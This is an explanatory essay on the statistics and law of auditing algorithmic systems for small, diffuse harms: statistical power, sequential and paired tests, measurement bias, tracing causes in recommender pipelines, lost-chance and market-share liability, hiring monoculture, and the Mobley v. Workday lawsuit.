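An auditor who doesn't know which workers are losing out may test many subgroups, but then needs a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. For 100 subgroups, the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 100. Each comparison then needs about 2.4 times as many observations to detect the same shift, while each subgroup has only a fraction of the data.

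*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests an audit method that searches a language model's errors for patterns. The method compares each candidate pattern with decoys that have no real connection to the errors, then checks the patterns that pass on data held back from the search. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the chance of confirming a false pattern on one benchmark from 8.4% to 3.7%. But in simulations with realistic sample sizes, the method rarely confirmed any real patterns when two groups' error rates differed by 5 to 15 percentage points, so it would have almost no chance of detecting shifts a hundred times smaller.

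According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), fixed thresholds for the size of a gap often flag small intersectional groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, for gaps that are essentially noise, and miss substantial gaps in larger groups. The paper proposes ordinary significance tests for large groups and Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with prior assumptions, for small ones.

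### Why small audits exaggerate what they find

With 2,000 chances per group, a measured gap has to be at least 1.3 percentage points to be statistically significant. The true shift on the job site is 0.1 points. Any audit of this size that finds a significant gap will therefore overstate the size of the shift at least 13-fold, and in about a third of these audits the gap will wrongly be in favour of group B.

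A larger sample reduces the exaggeration. With 100,000 chances per group, a statistically significant gap is at least 1.9 times the true gap, and it almost never has the wrong sign. With 740,000, significant gaps are about 12% too large on average.

Selective publication can mislead people who read audits. If 100 auditors each collected 2,000 chances per group, about five would find a significant gap. If only those five published, readers would see large, contradictory effects. The average of all 100 estimates would usually be within about 0.07 points of the truth, so auditors should publish their estimates whether or not they are significant.

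Small samples can distort estimates in either direction even without selective publication. When *Access Denied* (2025) cut the sample in its test audits by 70%, about a third of the measured values fell outside the confidence interval from the full data.

### What a null result rules out

An audit with 2,000 chances per group would find no difference between the groups about 95% of the time, whether or not the job site had its tilt, so a null result from it is almost no evidence of fairness.

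Audits of prediction software in education often have too little power as well. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, studied ABROCA, a fairness measure for models that predict outcomes such as whether a student will drop out. For each group, the auditor plots the share of dropouts the model correctly flags against the share of other students it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. ABROCA is the area between the two groups' curves. It can't be negative, so chance differences between the curves produce a positive score even for a fair model.

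No standard probability distribution fitted these chance scores well. Borchers therefore shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a higher score than the real data. In the simulations, the true difference between groups was the difference in the area under their curves, which is the chance that the model ranks a random dropout above a random student who stays. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between two groups, the test reached 80% power only when the areas differed by at least 0.1, a large gap. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 cases. If one group or one outcome made up 90% of the cases, even 2,000 were too few to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably. Borchers notes that earlier studies that declared models fair had typically not considered power.

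An audit that detects one problem can still be too small to rule out another. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021), volunteers posted 477 ads on Facebook and Google before the 2018 US midterm elections to test whether the companies' political advertising rules led them to wrongly block non-election ads. Google made no mistakes, while Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2% of the ads, including 17.5% of those for government websites. The researchers found no evidence of political bias in the mistakes. But if half of the 477 ads had leaned left and half right, with an overall error rate of about 4%, the audit would have had 80% power only for a gap of at least roughly 5 points, such as 1.6% against 6.8%. Matias and colleagues point out that each extra feature an audit varies means either a larger sample or less precise answers.

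Auditors can measure their power by planting a shift of known size in real data and counting how often their test finds it. This accounts for correlations that a formula might miss. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for checking whether AI models have an unfair advantage on benchmarks, does this with 200 maths problems. Its main test detected a planted advantage of ten points at least 95% of the time and one of five points about half the time. A stricter rule, which guards against other explanations, detected the ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits.

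### Showing that the harm is small

To argue that a system is fair enough, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the shift is too large and looks for evidence against it. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies' internal audits might prefer to reverse the usual hypotheses in this way. The auditor chooses a margin in advance and concludes that the shift is smaller only if the whole 90% confidence interval is within the margin in both directions. If the site is in fact perfectly fair, 80% power requires

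$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\text{margin}^2}$$

chances per group. For a baseline of 5% and a margin of 0.1 points, that is about 810,000.

The margin should depend on the total harm it allows. On a site where group B has 100 million chances a year, a margin of 0.1 points allows a loss of just under 100,000 appearances. Showing that the loss is below 10,000 would take a margin of 0.01 points and about 81 million chances per group, a sample that only the site's own logs could supply.

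An auditor with a smaller sample can at least report an upper bound on the loss. If $\hat{d}$ is the measured shortfall in group B's rate and $N$ is its number of chances in a year, the 95% upper bound is

$$L_{\max} = N\,(\hat{d} + 1.645 \times SE).$$

If an audit with 2,000 chances per group measured no gap, the upper bound on group B's loss would still be about 1.1 million appearances a year, more than a fifth of the 5 million the group should get. A reader who saw this number would be unlikely to find the null result reassuring. The bound applies only to the group's net loss.

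A targeted audit, which looks for weak spots instead of sampling at random, can't provide such a bound. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) analyses audits in which people choose each new test case after seeing earlier results. It tests two claims separately. The first is that the system performs acceptably for every subgroup above a minimum size. The second is that this particular auditor's search will eventually find a subgroup where it doesn't. Rejecting the second claim means only that the system passed this audit. It would show that the system has no such weak spot only if the auditor's method were certain to find one given enough time. The tests sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases, but a sample that small can reveal only large failures.

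### Paired tests with few differences

A paired test can reduce the required sample enormously, because whatever the two halves of a pair share cancels out. Only pairs with different results carry information about the shift. If $D$ is the share of such pairs and $d$ is the shift, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is approximately

$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times D}{d^2}.$$

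| Pairs in which only one listing reaches a top slot | Pairs needed to detect a shift of 0.1 points |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the tilt causes every difference) | 7,800 |
| 1% | 78,000 |
| 2% | 157,000 |
| 9.4% (the two results are independent) | 740,000 |

In the best case, the auditor reruns each search on a fixed ranking system and changes only the group signal. About eight of 7,800 pairs would then differ, all against group B. This would be significant, because six or more differences in one direction and none in the other are enough. If the ranking is random and the two runs are independent, pairing does not reduce the sample the auditor needs. Control pairs of identical requests give a rough estimate of $D$ in advance.

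Large reductions in sample size are available mainly to the company, which can rerun a search from its logs while holding everything else fixed. An outsider can create two profiles and compare their results, but the recruiters, competing candidates and ranking model on the site keep changing.

### Finding a total without finding its source

As in the example of 100 hiring positions, an auditor can pool data to detect a shift that is too small to see in any one place. If the 740,000 chances per group are spread evenly over 100 job categories with the same tilt, a test of all the categories together would detect the tilt 80% of the time, but a test of one category would detect it only about 6% of the time. The auditor could therefore establish the tilt overall without being able to prove it in any particular category.

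Khaziev and colleagues built this trade-off into their test of clothing searches. Their overall test uses the results for all skin tones at once, and the follow-up tests of individual skin tones have less power. The overall test can therefore be significant when none of the follow-up tests are.

Shifts in opposite directions cancel in a total, but an auditor can instead combine the strength of the evidence from each category. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare ways to do this for many streams of data, such as demographic groups or locations. The standard method uses only the stream with the strongest evidence and raises its threshold as the number of streams grows. Multiplying the evidence across streams detects a shift much faster when many streams have one, but streams without a shift can reduce the product. The paper also presents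 a balanced test that does well whether few or many streams have a shift. When many do, the expected time to detection falls roughly in proportion to the number of streams.

A positive result from any of these tests means only that at least one stream has shifted. Multiplying evidence across streams requires their chance errors to be independent. If a single model update affects every category at once, the combined evidence will look stronger than it is.

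### Monitoring logs as they arrive

A company or regulator with access to logs doesn't have to fix a sample size in advance, but repeating an ordinary significance test as data come in makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests all the data collected so far every week for a year, and stops at the first significant result, would accuse a fair site nearly a third of the time.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this with a test in the form of a game. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets on the difference between one result from each group. If $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are 1 when the listing reaches a top slot and 0 when it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, then after each round

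$$\text{new wealth} = \text{old wealth} \times \left(1 + \lambda\,(Y_A - Y_B)\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the gambler gains 1% when only group A's listing appears and loses 1% when only group B's does. On a fair site, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every round and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

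On the tilted job site, a gambler who knew the best bet size would reach 20 after about 560,000 rounds on average. In practice, the method has to learn the bet size from earlier results, so it needs more rounds. Halving the shift still multiplies the number of rounds by at least about four. Correlated listings are easier to handle, because the gambler can bet once per search on the average difference between the groups.

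Chugg and colleagues tested the betting test on credit, census and insurance data. Repeated ordinary tests produced far more false alarms than intended, while the betting test kept to the intended rate and usually detected unfair models sooner than a corrected version of the ordinary tests. The betting test can also detect a tilt that begins after a model update. But its guarantee requires the gap to persist once it appears, so it might miss a tilt that comes and goes with successive updates.

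### Errors that more data can't fix

All these calculations concern sampling error. A measured shift also includes bias, which here means a consistent error in how the auditor selects, labels or counts results:

$$\text{measured shift} = \text{true shift} + \text{bias} + \text{sampling error}.$$

Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but bias does not. Suppose the job site is fair, but the auditor's software fails to recognize some names with accents and misses a few of group B's appearances. If this lowers the group's measured rate by 0.1 points, an audit with 740,000 chances per group would wrongly find the site unfair about 80% of the time, and one with 100 million chances per group would do so almost every time. An equal bias in the other direction would hide a real tilt just as reliably.

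One of Żatuchin's brand datasets had a much larger error of this kind. The original software searched for brand names as lower-case strings and counted the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, presumably because the letters "ey" occur in words such as "they" and "money". A corrected count found the firm in 437. Collecting more answers would have made the wrong figure of 78% more precise without correcting it, and so would combining many audits that use the same software.

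An auditor can check for counting errors by hand. If the auditor examines 3,000 randomly chosen results from a group and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 0.1%. That limit is as large as the tilt on the job site, and lowering it to a tenth of the tilt would take 30,000 checks. Selection is harder to check, because the auditor would need the missing results of people who decline to take part or to report their race.

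## Tracing a shift to its cause and its victims

Suppose an audit of the imaginary job site has enough data and accurate labels, and finds that group B's listings reach the top slots 4.9% of the time instead of 5.0%. The auditor still doesn't know whether the ranking software caused the gap, which part of the software to fix, or which workers lost out, and needs different evidence to answer each question.

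### Users, rivals and past clicks

Recruiters could be causing the gap. If they click group B's listings slightly less often than equally suitable ones from group A, a model that predicts clicks will learn to rank group B lower, even in searches by recruiters who treat both groups alike.

Competition can produce the same gap even when the site treats both groups the same. Suppose the site fills ten top slots at random from all the suitable listings. If group A's workers are in trades with 200 suitable listings per search and group B's are in trades with 204, each group A listing has a 5.0% chance of a top slot and each group B listing has a 4.9% chance. Some competition is artificial. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) mentions online sellers who post near-identical copies of a listing to raise the chance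 that the system recommends one of them.

Past clicks can then widen a gap, whatever its source. In Sharma and colleagues' general model, a recommendation and the user's response to it both become training data for later recommendations. A listing that gets fewer views gets fewer clicks, so it ranks lower next time. Suppose recruiters' habits alone would put group B 0.02 percentage points behind, and each monthly update keeps 80% of the previous month's gap. The gap then grows towards 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.1 points.

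If recruiters had never had this habit, there would be no gap. Without the feedback, the gap would be 0.02 points, or 80% smaller. These reductions of 100% and 80% add up to 180%, so they can't be read as each cause's share of the gap. If recruiters dropped the habit today, about half of the gap would remain after three months, but an auditor who tested the recruiters then would find them unbiased.

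### Changing the inputs

*Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that most audits can't separate such explanations because they look only at what the system recommended. A recommendation depends on the training data, the user's information and the algorithm, so a measure of the output alone combines the effects of all three. The paper's example is an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests others. A standard measure of variety would give this user's feed a low score, although the lack of variety reflects the user's taste.

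They propose counterfactual metrics, which compare the actual recommendation with what the system would have recommended if some input had been different. The auditor decides which changes to allow, chooses an outcome such as the next recommendation, and defines a number that summarizes how the outcome responds. One such number is reachability, the highest probability with which a user could get item $k$ by changing a limited number of their own ratings:

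$$\text{reachability} = \max_{w \in W} P(Y^w = k),$$

where $W$ is the set of allowed changes and $Y^w$ is the recommendation after change $w$. Someone who wants to switch industries, and who edits their profile repeatedly without ever seeing a job in the new one, has low reachability for those jobs. A second metric, stability, measures how much one user's recommendations could change if a few other users behaved differently.

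Both metrics take the largest possible effect on one user, whereas a diffuse harm is a sum of small effects on many providers. Akpinar and colleagues allow averages in place of maximums and leave group-level metrics to future work. On the job site, the auditor could measure the average change in group B's output probability after each of these changes:

| Input to change | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
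| The name or other group signal in a listing | The model responds to the signal |
| Past clicks on group B's listings, raised to the level of equally suitable listings before retraining | The model passes on recruiters' past behaviour |
| The number of rival listings in each search | Group B faces more competition |

The first change is an ordinary paired test, which an outsider can run. If the test finds nothing, the gap could still come from clicks or competition. The second change is much harder because it requires retraining the model, which no outsider can do on a live site. Akpinar and colleagues say that an auditor needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, but they count the training data among those inputs.

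Sharma and colleagues extend these metrics to a series of recommendations, in which a user's response to one changes the data the system later trains on. They distinguish interventional questions, about what would happen if users behaved differently, from counterfactual questions, about what would have happened given everything that actually took place. Deciding how to repair the job site requires answering interventional questions, while compensating people for last year's losses requires answering counterfactual ones, which involve quantities that they concede are hard or even impossible to obtain in practice.

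### When providers respond to the ranking

Replaying old searches with a different ranking holds the listings and prices fixed, but providers adapt to how a platform ranks them. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, examine this problem in competition cases about steering, where a platform directs users towards offers that serve its own interests. They argue that a gap in rankings doesn't by itself establish its cause or any harm. An investigator also has to work out how visibility affected users' choices, what the platform would otherwise have displayed, why it treated the offers differently, and whether the suspected harm followed. An unsorted list isn't a suitable baseline, because sorting is part of the service.

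Franck and Peitz's simplest model gives an offer the score $s = v - \alpha p$, where $v$ is its value to the user, $p$ is its price and $\alpha$ is the weight the platform puts on price. Suppose one product is worth $10 to a user and costs $5, and another is worth $8 and costs $4. With $\alpha = 1$, the platform recommends the first product, and the user gains $5 after paying for it. If the platform raises $\alpha$ to 3, the scores become −5 and −4, so it recommends the second product and the user gains only $4. At fixed prices, the new rule costs the user $1. But if the first seller cuts the price to $4.50 to win back the recommendation, the user gains $5.50, which is 50 cents more than under the original rule. Franck and Peitz warn that the estimated effect can change sign depending on whether the counterfactual holds prices fixed or lets sellers adjust them.

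The job site could have a similar problem. If some workers in group B stopped renewing their listings because few recruiters saw them, a replay of last year's searches would leave those workers out and understate the loss.

### Finding the decisive component

Once an auditor has evidence that the system contributes to a gap, the next step is to find the faulty part. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that switching off one component at a time usually fails to find it when components overlap. If two retrieval routes both find a listing, switching off either one leaves the listing on the page, so neither seems to matter.

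The method starts with a written specification called an accountability contract. The contract names one event to explain, such as a certain film's absence from a user's top ten. It also lists the controls the auditor may change, who is responsible for each, the one alternative setting allowed for each, and the later stages that must run again after a change.

The software then replays the recommendation under every permitted combination of settings. Nine retrieval routes that can each be on or off give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. For each one, the software merges the routes' results and ranks them again, because turning off a route also changes which competitors get through. It records whether the film reaches the top ten.

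Finally, the software searches the 512 outcomes for cases in which a control is decisive. A control counts as responsible if, after some set of other changes that leave the outcome as it was, changing that control reverses it. If the smallest such set contains $\kappa$ other changes, the control's degree of responsibility is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\kappa}.$$

A control that reverses the outcome by itself has a degree of 1. Two routes that both find the same listing each have a degree of 1/2.

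Li, Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a real viewing history. Seven of their nine routes found *Mary Poppins*, but the final ranking put it only 15th. One of the other two routes, SimpleX-I2I, never found the film, and switching it off alone changed nothing. Switching off three other routes also left the film out, but when SimpleX-I2I was switched off as well, *Mary Poppins* rose to sixth place. This gives SimpleX-I2I a degree of responsibility of 1/4. It had been supporting competing films, which had taken up the limited places in the merged list.

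The test covered 258,809 cases from a film-rating site, Amazon beauty products and an online shop, each involving an item that the user later chose. Testing one control at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the pairs made up of a case and a control responsible for it. A search that tried only 128 random combinations of controls for each pair found between 71% and 94%. A large platform would need a shortcut like this, since 20 on-off controls already have more than a million combinations.

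A disadvantaged provider would complain about exclusions, but these were much harder to explain than appearances. Every item that appeared had at least one responsible control, because switching off all the routes removes everything. Only 2.4% to 10.2% of exclusions had a responsible control. For the rest, no permitted change brought the item into the top ten. The final ranking model may have been the cause, but the experiments only reran it and did not treat it as a control.

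The verdicts also depend on how the system merges its routes. Li, Luo and colleagues compared three merging rules and found that switching from one to another rarely changed whether an item appeared (at most 2.4% of cases). But for items excluded under both rules, the sets of responsible routes differed by 21% to 54%. All these results come from systems that the researchers rebuilt from public designs and that always give the same result for the same input. How often components overlap like this on commercial platforms is unknown.

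### From incidents to a total

Adding up such verdicts would not explain group B's 100,000 lost appearances. A retrieval route might be responsible for excluding thousands of group B's listings and just as many of group A's, which would leave no gap between the groups. It might also be responsible for including thousands of others. The degrees of responsibility don't add up to a meaningful total either. If an appearance depends on two controls and changing either one would prevent it, each control has a degree of 1, so the degrees for that single appearance add up to 2.

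To explain a total, the auditor has to replay the whole log and recalculate the group's loss under each combination of settings. Overlap can mislead here too. Suppose the retrieval stage and the scoring model both put the same 100,000 appearances out of reach:

| Components corrected | Group B's loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100,000 |
| Retrieval only | 100,000 |
| Scoring only | 100,000 |
| Both | 0 |

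Correcting the two components one at a time would seem to show that neither causes the gap. That could defeat a lawsuit under the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, which requires proof that a specific practice caused it.

One solution is to average each component's effect over every order in which the company could make the corrections. Whichever correction comes second gets credit for all 100,000 appearances, so each component's average is 50,000. These averages, called Shapley values, always add up to the total. Li, Luo and colleagues found them unreliable for single incidents. When an exclusion had a responsible control, the control with the highest Shapley score was responsible only 25% to 61% of the time. Shapley values are a reasonable convention for dividing a total, though other conventions would divide it differently.

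### One missed appearance in 951

Of group B's 100 million chances in a year, 95.1 million end without an appearance. Under the baseline, 95 million would have. If the tilt only removes appearances and never adds any, the probability that it caused a given miss is

$$\frac{0.951 - 0.950}{0.951} = \frac{1}{951}.$$

Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the plaintiff's loss. No worker could show this for any particular search, although the group almost certainly lost about 100,000 appearances.

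Epidemiologists face the same problem when a chemical slightly raises the rate of a common disease. If $R$ is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, the probability that the exposure caused a given case is $(R-1)/R$, which exceeds one half only when the exposure more than doubles the risk. Some US courts have required evidence of a doubling in cases about drugs and toxic substances. A missed appearance could never meet that test. Even if the site had never shown group B, and all 100 million chances had ended in a miss, the exclusion would have caused only 5 million of the misses, or one in 20.

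Epidemiologists can count excess cases, the number of cases in a group beyond what the baseline predicts, without identifying which individuals account for the excess. France recorded about 15,000 more deaths than expected during the heatwave of August 2003, and calculating that figure did not require deciding which of the dead would have survived a cooler month. The 11,513 recommendations that Black applicants lost in the pymetrics data are the same kind of count.

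An excess can differ from the number of people affected. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988 that an exposure can cause some cases and prevent others, or bring forward cases that would have happened anyway. Suppose the job site's tilt removes 600,000 of group B's appearances and adds 500,000 different ones. The net loss is still 100,000, but the tilt now accounts for about one miss in 159.

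Over a whole year, a worker with 2,000 chances loses two appearances on average. If the losses fall at random, about 86% of the group's workers lose at least one, so any given worker was probably affected at some point. But a single appearance is worth little, and far fewer workers lose an interview. The group loses 1,000 interviews because of the tilt, so at most 2% of its workers lose one.

If the company's ranking is fixed and its logs are complete, it can improve on these averages by rerunning every search with a corrected model and listing the appearances that change. But many corrections would restore group B's rate to 5.0%, and each would produce its own list of victims. Adding a little to all of the group's scores would help listings that had just missed a top slot, while retraining on different data might help others. If the ranking is stochastic, even a perfect replay gives only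 probabilities.

### How courts handle losses nobody can assign

Some courts compensate people for a lost chance instead of the lost outcome, as with the actress who missed her interview. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of surviving lung cancer from 39% to 25%. The patient would probably have died anyway, but Washington's highest court let the claim proceed. Britain's House of Lords rejected a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where the chance of a cure had fallen from 42% to 25%.

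The problem with this approach on the job site is that each claim is small. If an interview is worth $1,000, the average worker in group B loses $20 a year. Nobody would sue over that, even though the group's total loss is $1 million.

Market-share liability addresses uncertainty about who caused a harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer after their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy, but they couldn't prove which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. Group B's workers instead know which site ranked them but not which of them it harmed. The doctrine would fit better if a worker had lost a job after several vendors' models, all with the same fault, had screened similar applications and nobody had recorded which model handled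 which application.

The legal scholar David Rosenberg argued in 1984 that companies in mass-exposure cases should pay in proportion to the probability that they caused each loss. If the site paid 1/951 of the value of each missed appearance, the total would equal the value of 100,000 appearances, so the site would bear the full cost of its tilt. But most of the money would go to workers for searches in which they had lost nothing, and those who did lose an interview would get a small fraction of its value. The main argument for this scheme is therefore that it would deter harm.

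Class actions are another way to combine small claims, and the law has long allowed some statistical proof in employment class actions. In *Pettway v. American Cast Iron Pipe Co.* (1974), a federal appeals court accepted a formula for sharing back pay across a group when nobody could reconstruct who would have got which job. The Supreme Court has since become stricter. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), it refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over decisions that thousands of local managers had made. It left more room for class actions over a single biased test that an employer gives to everyone, which is closer to how ranking software works.

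### The same people rejected everywhere

A shared vendor can cause losses that would otherwise be spread out to fall on the same people. If ten employers each use a different screening model, an applicant whom one model underrates may still score well with another. If all ten use similar models, the same error can lower the applicant's score at all ten.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern, which they call systemic rejection, in the pymetrics data. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten. The researchers calculated their own baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and systemic rejection exceeded it at every number of applications.

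Part of the explanation is how pymetrics ran its assessments. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, pymetrics reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company. Two employers could therefore see the same score without the applicant knowing.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large employers. In that experiment, the rate of systemic rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. They take the contrast as evidence that the shared vendor is the cause. But real applicants differ in ability, while the fictitious ones were designed to be about equally appealing. If a tenth of real applicants were weak enough that each employer, judging independently, would reject them 91% of the time, that alone would leave about 4%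 of all applicants with ten rejections out of ten. The data show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how much of the clustering comes from sharing a vendor.

The researchers could also rerun the models, which is impossible with human recruiters. They scored 939 applicants with 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52, so no one was rejected by all of them. In a simulation of people applying to a realistic range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected from every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

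In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, is worse for applicants as a whole. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. If they do share one, the applicant it ranks second misses the first job but gets the next. With separate algorithms, an applicant whom every employer ranks second can get no job at all if each employer has a different first choice. When rankings are random, each person's chance of being left out is the same under both systems.

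They also question whether monoculture makes it more likely that a whole group will be shut out. It does if every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, since a shared algorithm then excludes that group for certain. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one can't exclude an entire group, but a combination of different ones still might. A single algorithm is also easier to audit, because its results don't depend on interactions between algorithms.

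Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a loss. Kathleen Creel, one of Bommasani's co-authors, argues that applicants whom software screens out everywhere never get a chance because no human considers them, and proposes that employers add some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan reply that human consideration is worth little unless it changes who gets the jobs. They study a market with a fixed number of jobs, whereas pymetrics recommends everyone above a score of 0.5. A fixed threshold makes large-scale systemic rejection possible, but the number of people who end up unemployed still depends mainly on the number of jobs.

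Hedden and Raghavan's argument is weaker on whether the same people lose year after year. They expect any decent algorithm to respond to new qualifications and recent work, which would change who ends up at the bottom. But an applicant whose game results stay on file for 330 days can't improve them in that time, and most people can't wait that long for a job. Hedden and Raghavan accept one objection to monoculture, that several independent algorithms can together identify good candidates more accurately than one. An employer could get much of the same benefit by averaging many algorithms into one, if that proves practical.

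When a vendor's model is biased against a group, the number of employers using it matters more than which applicants it ranks at the very bottom. If 100 employers used unrelated models, some would probably favour group B and others group A, so the gaps would partly cancel. If all 100 use one model, it favours the same group at every employer, and the gaps add up.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California raises all of these problems. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says employers using its platform rejected all of his more than 100 applications, some within hours. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim proceed. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its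 customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines their shared injury as having to compete "on unequal footing", regardless of their qualifications or how often employers rejected them, so applicants don't have to prove that they would otherwise have got a particular job. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Lin also held that differences between employers don't defeat the case if statistics can prove the net effect of a common policy. The standard at this stage was low, and the court left Workday free to challenge the group once both sides had gathered evidence.

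Workday has since lost two rulings, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June 2026 Workday failed to get claims under California law dismissed, and in July Lin refused to let it appeal immediately against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex and disability as well as age.

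Workday's reply of 10 November disputes each step in the causal argument. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the three features at issue came from two different companies, were trained on different data and work only if an employer turns them on. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages.

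In its most interesting argument, Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The second group isn't a useful control, because the plaintiffs' experiences aren't precise enough to reveal a difference. The plaintiffs themselves cite testimony that employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, so more than nine in ten applications fail anyway. Even a substantial tilt would leave most people with the same run of rejections from both kinds of employer.

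A stronger test would compare how older and younger applicants fared before and after each employer turned a feature on, using employers that never turned it on as a control. That would require applicants' ages, or estimates based on details such as graduation dates, and a record of which applications the software scored. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools put anyone at a disadvantage. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.
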